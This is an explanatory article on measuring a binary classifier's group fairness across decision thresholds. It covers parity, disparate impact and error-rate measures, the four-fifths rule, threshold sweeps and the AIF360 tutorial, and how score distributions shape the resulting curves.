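# Measuring the fairness of a classifier across decision thresholds

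## Scores, thresholds and measures of group fairness

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, positive and negative. Lenders use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, employers to choose candidates for interview, and hospitals to pick patients for extra care. In most classifiers, a statistical model first gives each case a score that rises with the likelihood of the positive outcome and is often an estimate of its probability. The classifier then labels cases with scores above a cutoff, called the decision threshold, as positive and the rest as negative. How fairly the classifier treats different groups depends on both the model and the threshold, so an analyst who wants a full assessment computes accuracy and fairness at many thresholds and plots the results as curves.

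Those curves need a measure of fairness, and researchers have proposed a great many. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, cite a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions. They add that the choice among them has consequences: when the news organisation ProPublica and the company Northpointe argued in public over a tool for predicting reoffending, the quarrel was at bottom about which measure was the right one. *AI Fairness 360* introduced an open-source toolkit from IBM Research that gathers more than 71 such metrics, and four of them recur throughout work on thresholds: the statistical parity difference, the disparate impact ratio, the equal opportunity difference and the average odds difference. All four measure group fairness, the goal that groups should receive similar treatment or outcomes. (Individual fairness, by contrast, is the goal that similar individuals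 should.)

### From a score to a decision

In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) define the second step using a score f(x) for case x and a threshold τ. The decision is 1 (positive) when f(x) > τ and 0 (negative) otherwise. Training determines f by adjusting the model's parameters until the scores fit past cases as well as possible. The threshold is chosen separately, and whoever runs the system can change it without retraining the model. A system's operating point is the threshold it uses, together with the resulting error rates.

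Take an invented employer who gives 1,000 applicants a score between 0 and 1. An applicant is truly positive if they would do the job well. Suppose the employer takes everyone on for a trial month and so learns the true outcome for all of them. (Real employers seldom find out how the people they turned away would have done, which is a problem for every measure that relies on true outcomes.) Of the applicants, 400 belong to the unprivileged group and 600 to the privileged group, which in the usage of Bellamy and colleagues is the one with a historical and systematic advantage. With the cutoff at 0.5, the counts are these:

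| Group | Truly positive, above cutoff | Truly positive, below cutoff | Truly negative, above cutoff | Truly negative, below cutoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged | 60 | 40 | 30 | 270 | 400 |
| Privileged | 240 | 60 | 60 | 240 | 600 |
| Both | 300 | 100 | 90 | 510 | 1,000 |

The four middle columns show the true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, in that order. A group's base rate is the share of its people who are truly positive, which is the sum of the first two of these columns divided by the group's total. Whatever the cutoff, the base rate is 100/400 = 0.25 for the unprivileged group and 300/600 = 0.50 for the privileged group.

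The other basic rates do depend on it. The selection rate is the share of a group above the cutoff, whether or not they belong there:

- Unprivileged: (60 + 30)/400 = 0.225
- Privileged: (240 + 60)/600 = 0.50

The true positive rate (TPR) looks only at the truly positive people and is the share of them above the cutoff:

- Unprivileged: 60/100 = 0.60
- Privileged: 240/300 = 0.80

The false positive rate (FPR) is the same share among the truly negative:

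- Unprivileged: 30/300 = 0.10
- Privileged: 60/300 = 0.20

A good candidate from the unprivileged group has a 60% chance of selection, while an equally good one from the privileged group has an 80% chance. An unsuitable candidate also does better in the privileged group, with a 20% chance compared with 10% in the unprivileged group.

### Balanced accuracy

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, here (300 + 510)/1,000 = 0.81. It is a poor measure when positives are rare. If only 20 people in 1,000 have a disease, a test that labels everyone healthy is 98% accurate but detects no cases. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the true positive rate and the true negative rate (1 − FPR). The test in this example has a true positive rate of 0 and a true negative rate of 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as deciding by coin toss.

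For the employer's 1,000 applicants together, the true positive rate is 300/400 = 0.75 and the true negative rate is 510/600 = 0.85:

balanced accuracy = (0.75 + 0.85)/2 = 0.80

Plain accuracy is higher for the unprivileged group than for the privileged group (330/400 = 0.825 against 480/600 = 0.80), but balanced accuracy is lower, at (0.60 + 0.90)/2 = 0.75 against (0.80 + 0.80)/2 = 0.80. In the unprivileged group, the model correctly turns down 90% of the negatives but finds only 60% of the good candidates. Three quarters of the group are truly negative, so plain accuracy weights the first rate three times as heavily as the second.

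Balanced accuracy gives each class half the weight, however small the class is. In the disease example, one missed patient therefore lowers the figure as much as 49 false alarms, which may or may not match a hospital's priorities. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use the same name for plain accuracy averaged over the protected groups, which for the employer would be (0.825 + 0.80)/2, or about 0.81.

### Four measures of the gap between groups

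The four fairness measures compare the groups' rates. Every difference here is the unprivileged group's rate minus the privileged group's, so a negative number means the unprivileged group has the lower rate, and zero means parity.

The statistical parity difference compares selection rates:

0.225 − 0.50 = −0.275

The disparate impact ratio divides the same two numbers, and parity is 1:

0.225/0.50 = 0.45

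The equal opportunity difference compares true positive rates, and so asks only about people who deserved selection:

0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20

The average odds difference is the mean of the TPR difference and the FPR difference:

((0.60 − 0.80) + (0.10 − 0.20))/2 = (−0.20 − 0.10)/2 = −0.15

These signs indicate a disadvantage only if the positive decision is the one people want, as with a job or a loan. When a tool flags defendants as likely to reoffend, the group with the higher selection rate is treated worse. Bellamy and colleagues deal with this by having the user declare which label is "favorable", and their examples include not being arrested.

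The first two measures express a different idea of fairness from the last two. Equal selection rates amount to what Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call independence, meaning that the decision is statistically independent of group membership. Equal true and false positive rates amount to separation, also known as equalized odds, which means that group membership makes no difference to the decision among people with the same true outcome. If the employer used a perfect classifier and selected exactly the 400 good candidates, the equal opportunity and average odds differences would both be zero, but the statistical parity difference would be 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25 and the disparate impact ratio would be 0.50, because the base rates differ.

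The usual objection to independence as a goal is that forcing equal selection rates can make a model less accurate where true outcomes differ between groups, as Pérez-Peralta and colleagues note. The usual reply is that the recorded outcomes may reflect past discrimination, for example when biased supervisors decided who had "done well", and that a measure which treats those records as the truth will miss it. The toolkit of Bellamy and colleagues can compute the statistical parity difference on both the recorded outcomes and the decisions, so an analyst can compare the two. In the example, the difference is −0.25 in the outcomes and −0.275 in the decisions, so at this cutoff the classifier slightly widens a gap that was already there.

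The average odds difference averages signed numbers, which can cancel out. A system with a TPR difference of −0.10 and an FPR difference of +0.10 scores zero, even though it rejects a larger share of the unprivileged group's suitable candidates and selects a larger share of its unsuitable ones than it does for the privileged group. The two differences are therefore worth checking separately. Small changes in the formula also matter. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues give a version that combines false positive rates with false negative rates (1 − TPR) before taking the absolute value. On the employer's counts, it yields 0.05, while the average odds difference is −0.15.

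### The four-fifths rule

Many fairness reports treat a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 as the line between acceptable and suspect. The number comes from American employment law. In 1971 the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that a hiring practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if the employer meant no harm, a doctrine lawyers call disparate impact. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not treat a rate above four-fifths as such evidence (EEOC, 2024). The employer in the example has a ratio of 0.45, far below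 the 0.8 threshold.

The legal rule is looser than a strict cutoff. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged members of a group from applying, while a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. For example, if five of ten applicants are selected from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.6, but selecting one more person from the second group would raise it to 0.8. The agencies also look first at the selection process as a whole. If the overall result shows no adverse impact, they usually leave its separate stages alone, including a classifier that only screens people for interview.

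The four-fifths rule compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. Fairness software calculates the disparate impact ratio by dividing by the rate of a fixed privileged group, so the ratio can rise above 1. To match the rule in both directions, an analyst comparing two groups would have to flag ratios above 1.25 as well as those below 0.8.

A ratio below 0.8 is also only the start of a legal case. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute at issue in *Griggs*, a plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the plaintiff can then point to an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

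In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion dated June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned as of July to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Title VII would not change, and private plaintiffs could still sue over disparate impact. Data analysts could also keep using the 0.8 threshold as a convention, but it has always been a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies and has no special mathematical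 significance.

### Calibration, ROC curves and the Theil index

Calibration is a property of the score itself. A score is calibrated if, among the cases given the score s, a share s are truly positive. For example, 70% of applicants scored 0.7 would do the job well. If the score is calibrated within each group, a given score corresponds to the same success rate in both. Selected people from the two groups can still succeed at different rates. Above the employer's cutoff of 0.5, 60 of 90 unprivileged candidates are truly positive (67%), compared with 240 of 300 privileged candidates (80%). Calibrated scores could produce this result if, among the candidates above the cutoff, the privileged ones tended to have higher scores.

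The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows how well a score separates positives from negatives by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the cutoff is above every score and selects no one, to (1, 1), where it is below every score and selects everyone. The employer's cutoff of 0.5 gives the point (0.15, 0.75) for all applicants together. Each group also has its own curve, and the same cutoff gives (0.10, 0.60) for the unprivileged group and (0.20, 0.80) for the privileged group.

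The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A score that ranks every positive above every negative has an AUC of 1, and a score unrelated to the outcome has an AUC of 0.5.

The Theil index measures inequality across individuals. Each person receives a benefit b of 2 for a false positive, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a false negative. The index is the average of (b/μ) ln(b/μ), where μ is the mean benefit. It is zero when all benefits are equal and about 0.14 for the employer's counts. It belongs to a family of entropy indices, and Pérez-Peralta and colleagues explain that these can be split into inequality within groups and inequality between groups.

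### The same model at a second cutoff

Suppose the employer lowers the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3 without changing the model, so every applicant keeps the same score. Another 70 people from the unprivileged group now clear the cutoff, of whom 25 are truly positive, along with another 120 from the privileged group, of whom 45 are truly positive.

The selection rates become 160/400 = 0.40 and 420/600 = 0.70, so the statistical parity difference is 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30, a wider gap than the −0.275 at the first cutoff. The true positive rates become 85/100 = 0.85 and 285/300 = 0.95, so the equal opportunity difference goes from −0.20 to −0.10. The employer's system has become less fair as measured by statistical parity difference but fairer as measured by equal opportunity difference.

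## How a threshold-sweep curve is made and read

The employer's two cutoffs supply two points on each of several curves. A threshold sweep supplies the rest by recomputing the same model's accuracy and fairness at many thresholds. The two points so far are these:

| Cutoff | Balanced accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Disparate impact ratio | Equal opportunity difference | Average odds difference |
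|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 | −0.30 | 0.57 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.275 | 0.45 | −0.20 | −0.15 |

The average odds difference is −0.15 at both cutoffs, but the TPR gap changes from −0.20 at 0.5 to −0.10 at 0.3, while the FPR gap changes from −0.10 to −0.20. A fairness curve can therefore stay flat even when the gaps it averages change considerably.

### The procedure

1. Divide the data at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set, and train the model on the first.
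2. Use the model to score every case in the validation set.
3. Choose a grid of thresholds, for example 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on.
4. At each threshold, label the cases above it positive and the rest negative. Count true and false positives and negatives in each group, and compute balanced accuracy and the fairness measures from the counts.
5. Plot the results with the threshold on the horizontal axis, balanced accuracy on the left vertical axis and one fairness measure on the right.
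6. Draw a vertical line at the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy.
7. Apply that single threshold to the test set and report the values there.

The validation set matters because a model can memorise its training data. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree trained under a fairness constraint with another toolkit. The tree was 100% accurate on its training data, so both groups had a true positive rate of 1, with no gap between them. On new data the gap was 8.8 percentage points. A sweep on the training data would have shown no gap at nearly every cutoff.

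Step 7 guards against a milder version of the same problem. The analyst picks the threshold that performed best on the validation set, and some of that performance may be luck.

Since version 1.5, the Python library scikit-learn has automated much of this with a threshold tuner, *TunedThresholdClassifierCV*. By default, it tries 100 thresholds and picks the one with the best balanced accuracy. It uses cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the validation set. Users can also choose a different measure, as in an insurance example in the scikit-learn user guide, where the threshold that maximises the company's own measure of utility is about 0.02.

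The threshold choice in step 6 does not account for fairness and can reduce it. When Delaney and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of several existing fairness methods to raise their balanced accuracy, the gap in selection rates between groups grew. They recommend choosing thresholds for accuracy and fairness together.

### Sorting the scores once

A fast way to carry out step 4 is to sort each group's cases from the highest score to the lowest and move down the list, keeping a running count of the truly positive and truly negative cases passed so far. This is faster than going through all the cases again at every threshold. At any cutoff, the positives passed are the true positives and the negatives passed are the false positives. Subtracting these from the group's total positives and negatives gives the false negatives and true negatives.

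For the employer's unprivileged group, the running counts at a threshold of 0.5 are 60 positives and 30 negatives. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds 25 positives and 45 negatives, which brings the counts to 85 and 75 without recounting the first 90 people.

With n cases and T thresholds, the obvious method takes on the order of nT operations. Sorting takes on the order of n log n, after which each threshold needs only a lookup. The difference hardly matters for a single common cutoff, since a computer can quickly handle a few thousand cases and 50 thresholds either way. It matters much more when each group can have its own threshold. With k groups there are T^k combinations to try, and sorting reduces the number of operations from order nT^k to order T^k + n log n. Delaney and colleagues built their toolkit around this method, which programmers have long used to compute the area under the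 ROC curve. On Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, their search took 0.79 seconds with four groups, compared with 411 seconds for a version without the shortcut. Because the T^k term remains, adding a fifth group raised the faster search's time to 43 seconds. According to Delaney and colleagues, the threshold-based methods in IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit all use the slower kind of search.

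Sorting also shows that each curve is a staircase. The curve can change only when the cutoff passes somebody's score, so it has at most one step per distinct score. A grid samples the staircase at intervals, and the plotting software joins the samples with straight lines.

### The medical expenditure tutorial

The IBM toolkit comes with a worked example whose plot layout recurs in later research. In it, AIF 360 imagines a health organisation that scores people in order to decide who should get extra help with managing their care. The data come from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a large US survey. A person is truly positive if they had at least 10 medical visits, nights in hospital and similar contacts, as about 17% did. White non-Hispanic people are the privileged group and everyone else is the unprivileged group. A positive decision brings extra care, so a negative gap indicates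 a disadvantage. (The outcome records how much care people used, which may be less than they needed.)

The training set has 7,915 people, the validation set 4,749 and the test set 3,166. The first model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a person's characteristics into a probability. The sweep covers 50 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.50.

One of the two fairness curves shows the average odds difference, and the other shows 1 − min(DI, 1/DI), where DI is the disparate impact ratio. This quantity is 0 at parity and rises as DI moves away from 1, whichever group has the lower selection rate. The tutorial's target of less than 0.2 therefore amounts to applying the four-fifths rule in both directions.

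On the validation set, balanced accuracy peaks at a threshold of 0.19, close to the base rate of 17% for reasons that the next section explains. The same sweep on a second logistic regression, trained after reweighing, peaks at 0.22. The results at those two cutoffs are:

| Model and data | Threshold | Balanced accuracy | 1 − min(DI, 1/DI) | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Average odds difference |
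|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, validation | 0.19 | 0.7627 | 0.6066 | −0.2643 | −0.1608 | −0.1831 |
| Original, test | 0.19 | 0.7759 | 0.5738 | −0.2612 | −0.2228 | −0.2057 |
| Reweighed, validation | 0.22 | 0.7581 | 0.2939 | −0.0992 | +0.0242 | −0.0084 |
| Reweighed, test | 0.22 | 0.7539 | 0.2482 | −0.0872 | −0.0035 | −0.0151 |

A reader can calculate two selection rates from their ratio and difference. On the validation set, the original model selects about 17% of the unprivileged group and 44% of the privileged group. After reweighing, the rates are about 24% and 34%.

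Reweighing changes how much each training case counts, so that group and outcome become statistically independent in the training data. The weight for each combination of group and outcome is the share of cases it would have under independence, divided by its actual share. Among the employer's applicants, 40% belong to the unprivileged group and 40% are truly positive, so 16% would be both if group and outcome were independent. Only 10% actually are, so each of them gets a weight of 0.16/0.10 = 1.6. Truly positive people in the privileged group get 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. With these weights, and the corresponding ones for the negatives, both groups have a base rate of 40%. The model is then less likely to give the unprivileged group lower scores.

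In the tutorial, reweighing lowers balanced accuracy on the validation set by half a percentage point and removes most of the gaps. The average odds difference of −0.0084 slightly understates the gaps that remain, because the TPR gap of +0.024 and the FPR gap of −0.041 partly cancel. The FPR gap is calculated as twice the average odds difference minus the TPR gap. The cancellation is stronger in Prejudice Remover, another model from the tutorial, whose training penalises dependence on group membership. Its average odds difference on the validation set is only +0.025, but its TPR gap is +0.117 and its FPR gap is −0.066.

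The original model's equal opportunity difference went from −0.1608 on the validation set to −0.2228 on the test set, although neither the model nor the cutoff had changed. Chance could easily explain this. The test set contains only about 540 truly positive people. If they are split evenly between the groups and about 70% of them are above the cutoff, the standard error of the change between the two sets is about 0.05, nearly as large as the change of 0.062. An uneven split would make the standard error larger. The statistical parity difference, which is calculated from everyone in each group, changed little, from −0.2643 to −0.2612.

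The tutorial's code tries only one threshold, 0.19, on the test set, but the printed output still labels it as the threshold with the best balanced accuracy. Another threshold might have done better on that set.

The tutorial then applies the reweighed model, with its cutoff still at 0.22, to two later groups of survey respondents. The value of 1 − min(DI, 1/DI) is 0.1943 among 17,570 people in the first group and 0.2559 among 15,675 people in the second. Counting the validation and test sets, the model meets the 0.2 target on one of four datasets. The tutorial describes 0.2559 as "still within specs", which seems inconsistent with its target.

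### Sweeps, ROC curves and frontiers

An ROC curve for each group plots the same rates as a sweep but leaves the threshold off the axes, which can make the gap between groups look very different. At the employer's cutoff of 0.5, the TPR gap is 0.20, but the groups are at different points on their curves, with the unprivileged group at (0.10, 0.60) and the privileged group at (0.20, 0.80). Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 moves the unprivileged group to (0.25, 0.85). On a straight line between that group's two points, a false positive rate of 0.20 corresponds to a true positive rate of about 0.77, only 0.03 below the privileged group's 0.80.

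So the model separates good candidates from bad ones about equally well in both groups, at least in this region. Most of the 0.20 gap arises because a common cutoff is stricter for the unprivileged group, whose scores are lower. ROC curves are better for checking whether a score is less informative about one group, while a sweep is better for showing how a common cutoff affects people.

An accuracy-fairness frontier is a different object, although it too plots accuracy and fairness together. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, define it as the smallest fairness violation that any model of a given kind can achieve at each level of accuracy. The usual way to estimate it is to train a model to minimise

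prediction error + λ × unfairness

and then to train it again with many other values of λ. A larger λ buys more fairness at the cost of accuracy. Every point on the frontier thus comes from a different model, whereas every point on a sweep comes from the same model with a different cutoff. Taufiq and colleagues avoid the repeated training with a single network that takes λ as an input, but changing λ still changes people's scores.

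Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions*, a tutorial from another open-source toolkit, plots a small example of a frontier. Using records of 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, it trains a series of classifiers under two limits on unfairness. It then plots each classifier's balanced error (1 − balanced accuracy) against the larger of its gaps in false positive and false negative rates, leaving out any classifier that another beats on both measures. The plot compares models rather than cutoffs, although its name in the code is "performance sweep". A threshold-sweep curve also includes cutoffs that are both less accurate and less fair than another, which is useful if a system operates at one of them.

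An organisation that has bought a scoring model and can change only the cutoff needs the sweep. A developer who can still retrain the model needs the frontier, and often several frontiers to compare methods of reducing bias. The comparison can be inconclusive when the frontiers cross. In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) compared four methods on predicting people's professions from their biographies. They used seven rules for picking one model from each method's frontier, and each method came out best under at least one rule.

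The distinction is less sharp when each group can have its own threshold. According to *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), applying group-specific thresholds to one model's scores can achieve all the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, provided the scores are close to optimal. A standard sweep cannot, because it varies a single cutoff shared by everyone. Group-specific thresholds normally require the system to know each person's group at decision time, which Fairlearn lists as a key limitation and which may be unlawful in some settings.

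Sampling error affects frontiers as well as sweeps. Taufiq and colleagues evaluated one model on two different test samples from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending, and got two different curves. One curve looked clearly worse than the other between accuracies of 0.62 and 0.66, and a reader who did not know that both came from the same model could have attributed the difference to the training method.

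### How plotting choices change the picture

The range of the grid determines how much of the plot shows cutoffs that anyone would use. The IBM tutorial stops at 0.50. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) keeps the tutorial's two-axis layout but runs from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. Near either end of that range, a classifier selects nearly everyone or nearly no one, which is enough to shrink the differences between groups towards zero. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), for example, accuracy on COMPAS stays at 0.500 at cutoffs below 0.3, where the classifier is nearly constant and measured unfairness is trivially low. A wide grid can therefore make a model look fair over most of the plot.

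A sweep can miss a spike in the fairness curve that is narrower than the gap between thresholds. *CAFP* (2026), which proposes reducing bias by averaging the scores a person would get as a member of each group, uses 25 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99, so its gaps are about 0.04 wide.

Equal steps in the score usually cover unequal numbers of people. In the tutorial's validation set, about 83% of the unprivileged group and 56% of the privileged group have scores of 0.19 or less under the original model. On an axis from 0 to 1, all these people fall in the leftmost fifth of the plot, while the right half covers comparatively few. The alternative is to space the cutoffs by population, so that each of 50 steps changes the decision for 2% of people, or about 95 in the validation set. The horizontal axis then shows the share of people selected, which suits a programme with a fixed number of places.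 It is less suitable for a lender that refuses anyone above a certain probability of default, because the share selected at that cutoff will vary from one set of applicants to the next.

Plotting the signed gap, rather than its absolute value, shows which group is behind. If the equal opportunity difference rises steadily from −0.10 to +0.10 as the cutoff moves, its absolute value falls to zero and climbs again, so the plot shows a sharp V even though the gap changed steadily. The measure 1 − min(DI, 1/DI) also discards the direction, but it gives a particular ratio of selection rates the same score whichever group is favored. An earlier version of the IBM example, AIF 360's *Medical Expenditure Tutorial*, plotted the absolute value of 1 − DI, which lacks this symmetry. It scores 0.5 when the unprivileged group is selected at half the privileged group's rate, and 1 when it is selected at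 twice the rate.

The earlier version also let the software set the vertical scales. Automatic scaling stretches every curve to fill the frame, so a gap that varies between −0.01 and −0.02 looks as variable as one that varies between −0.1 and −0.2. The later version fixes the limits at 0.5 to 0.8 for balanced accuracy and −0.25 to 0.1 for the average odds difference, so readers can compare one model's plot with another's. The choice of limits still affects how large a change looks. The average odds difference improves by 0.175 between the original and reweighed models, each at its best cutoff. That change spans half the height of the plot, but it would span 9% of an axis showing the full possible range, from −1 to 1.

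When a plot has two vertical axes, the point where the curves cross has no meaning, because changing either scale would move it. Readers can also easily mistake where parity lies. On the tutorial's plot of the average odds difference, zero is about 70% of the way up, level with a balanced accuracy of 0.71, so a fairness curve that falls towards the bottom of the plot shows a growing disadvantage for the unprivileged group.

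## Why group gaps grow and shrink as the threshold moves

Most fairness curves start at zero, swell somewhere in the middle of the range and return to zero. This shape follows from arithmetic and would appear even with unlimited data. Let S_u(t) and S_p(t) be the shares of the unprivileged and privileged groups with scores above a threshold t. The statistical parity difference at t is

D(t) = S_u(t) − S_p(t)

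Both shares are 1 when t is below every score and 0 when t is above every score, so the gap is zero at both extremes. The same holds for the TPR gap, which compares only the truly positive people in each group, and for the FPR gap, which compares only the truly negative people.

Between the two ends, what matters is how many people in each group have scores close to the threshold. Raising it slightly, from t to t + h, excludes the people in that narrow band. They make up a share of about f_u(t) × h of the unprivileged group, where the density f_u(t) measures how tightly the group's scores are packed around t. The corresponding share of the privileged group is f_p(t) × h. The gap therefore changes at the rate

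D′(t) = f_p(t) − f_u(t)

As the threshold rises, D falls where the unprivileged group's score density is higher, because that group loses a larger share of its people, and rises where the privileged group's density is higher. The peaks and troughs of D therefore lie where the two densities cross.

The employer's figures follow this rule. Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.5 excludes 25% of the suitable unprivileged candidates and 15% of the suitable privileged ones, which widens the TPR gap by 10 percentage points. It also excludes 15% of the unsuitable unprivileged candidates and 25% of the unsuitable privileged ones, which narrows the FPR gap by the same amount.

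Huang, Tang and Chang (2024) warn in *AdapFair* that a small change in the threshold can reclassify many people near it and upset the balance between groups. The gap changes only if the share of people reclassified differs between groups. If the change excludes 8% of each group, the gap stays the same.

### Why groups have different score distributions

If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different score distributions. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, add that the spread of the scores depends on how informative the data are. A model with very informative data gives most people scores near 0 or 1, while a model with uninformative data gives nearly everyone a score close to the base rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel expect almost any two groups to differ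 in both average and spread.

They illustrate this with records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Their model of violent rearrest has an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so it ranks people about equally well in both groups. At a common threshold, Black defendants nevertheless have a much higher false positive rate, because more of them have scores above it. (A positive label is the unwanted one here.)

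Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. Everyone faces the same standard at the margin, which is the threshold, but error rates also count people far from it, and groups differ in how many such people they have. They conclude that gaps in error rates reflect the shapes of the distributions more than the quality of the decisions. However, they acknowledge that rearrest is an imperfect record of offending. If police catch a larger share of one group's offences, the distributions will differ for that reason too, and a plot of the scores cannot distinguish this from a real difference in offending.

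### When one group's scores are lower

The simplest difference between two groups' score distributions is a shift. In this invented example, every distribution is normal (bell-shaped) with a standard deviation of 1. In the privileged group, scores centre on 0 for truly negative people and on 2 for truly positive people. In the unprivileged group, both centres are half a point lower, at −0.5 and 1.5. These scores are not probabilities, but the argument about densities applies to any scale.

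| Threshold | TPR, unprivileged | TPR, privileged | TPR difference | TPR ratio | FPR difference | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.960 | 0.988 | −0.028 | 0.97 | −0.197 | −0.113 |
| 0.75 | 0.773 | 0.894 | −0.121 | 0.86 | −0.121 | −0.121 |
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.841 | −0.150 | 0.82 | −0.092 | −0.121 |
| 1.75 | 0.401 | 0.599 | −0.197 | 0.67 | −0.028 | −0.113 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.159 | −0.092 | 0.42 | −0.001 | −0.046 |
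| 4 | 0.006 | 0.023 | −0.017 | 0.27 | −0.000 | −0.008 |

The TPR difference is largest at a threshold of 1.75, where the two groups' densities for positives cross, halfway between their centres. Above that threshold, the difference shrinks towards zero, but the TPR ratio keeps falling, from 0.82 at a threshold of 1 to 0.27 at 4. Raising the threshold from 1.75 to 4 therefore makes the system appear much fairer when measured by the difference and much less fair when measured by the ratio.

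The difference and the ratio between two groups' true positive rates (TPRs) can move in opposite directions, even when both are calculated for the same people. Between thresholds of 3 and 4, the privileged group's TPR drops by 14 percentage points and the unprivileged group's by 6, so the difference narrows. But the unprivileged group loses 91% of its TPR and the privileged group loses 86%, so the ratio of unprivileged to privileged TPR falls.

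The same conflict affects the four-fifths rule, which compares the groups' selection rates. Suppose half of each group is truly positive. At a threshold of 0.5, the selection rates are 50% and 62%, and their ratio of 0.81 just passes. At a threshold of 3, the rates are 3.4% and 8.0%, and their ratio of 0.42 falls well below the required 0.8, even though the gap has shrunk from 12 points to less than 5.

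Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, finds the same pattern in American incomes for 2004, treating the poverty line as a movable cutoff:

| Cutoff, as a share of the poverty line | White people below | Black people below | Difference in points | Ratio of shares below (Black/white) | Ratio of shares above (white/Black) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125% | 14.9% | 31.0% | 16.1 | 2.08 | 1.23 |
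| 100% | 10.8% | 24.7% | 13.9 | 2.29 | 1.18 |
| 75% | 7.2% | 17.8% | 10.6 | 2.48 | 1.13 |

As the cutoff falls, the disparity grows if measured by the ratio of the groups' rates below it and shrinks if measured by the ratio of their rates above it. A ratio therefore depends on which outcome the analyst counts, whereas the difference between the rates is the same size either way. Scanlan argues that an analyst can't tell from either ratio, or from the difference, whether the forces separating two groups have grown stronger without allowing for how common the outcome is. His alternative is an estimated effect size, the distance between two normal distributions with equal spreads that would produce the observed rates. It is nearly constant in these data, at 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54. In the invented example it is 0.5 at every threshold, because the shift never changes.

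Two normal distributions with different spreads can break the pattern in which the two ratios move in opposite directions, as a later example shows. Scanlan therefore goes too far in describing the pattern as inherent in all but highly irregular distributions.

### What averaging does to the curve

In the shifted example, the FPR gap is largest at a threshold of −0.25 and the TPR gap is largest at 1.75. As the threshold rises from −0.25 to 1.75, the TPR gap grows sevenfold and the FPR gap shrinks to a seventh of its size, but the average odds difference stays between −0.113 and −0.121. The disadvantage falls almost entirely on truly negative people in the unprivileged group at −0.25, and on truly positive people in that group at 1.75.

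The average odds difference can also have two troughs. Suppose the model separates the classes much better, so that positives centre on 4 in the privileged group and 3.5 in the unprivileged group, while the negatives stay where they were. The troughs are then near −0.25 and 3.75, where the difference is about −0.099. Halfway between them, at 1.75, it is only −0.028. If both groups are the same size and have equal base rates, balanced accuracy also peaks at 1.75. The gap is then small at the most accurate threshold, but moving the threshold by one point in either direction more than doubles the gap, to −0.062.

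The average odds difference can change sign when the score is less informative about one group. Suppose the privileged group's centres stay at 0 and 2, but the unprivileged group's are at 0.5 and 1.5. The unprivileged group's positives then tend to score lower than the privileged group's and its negatives higher, so they are harder to tell apart. The average odds difference is +0.066 at a threshold of 0.25, zero at 1 and −0.066 at 1.75. At a threshold of 1, the TPR gap of −0.150 and the FPR gap of +0.150 cancel. Balanced accuracy peaks at that threshold in both groups, but the peak is 0.84 in the privileged group and only 0.69 in the unprivileged group.

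### When the spreads differ

Two groups with the same average score can still have gaps at almost every threshold. In another invented example, the scores of truly positive people average 2 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in the unprivileged group and 1 in the privileged group. The TPR gap is −0.094 at a threshold of 1, zero at 2 and +0.094 at 3.

The unprivileged group has the wider score distribution, so it has more people at both extremes. A low threshold therefore excludes more of the unprivileged group, and a high threshold selects more of it. The densities cross twice, at about 0.79 and 3.21, so the curve has a trough of −0.097 and a peak of +0.097.

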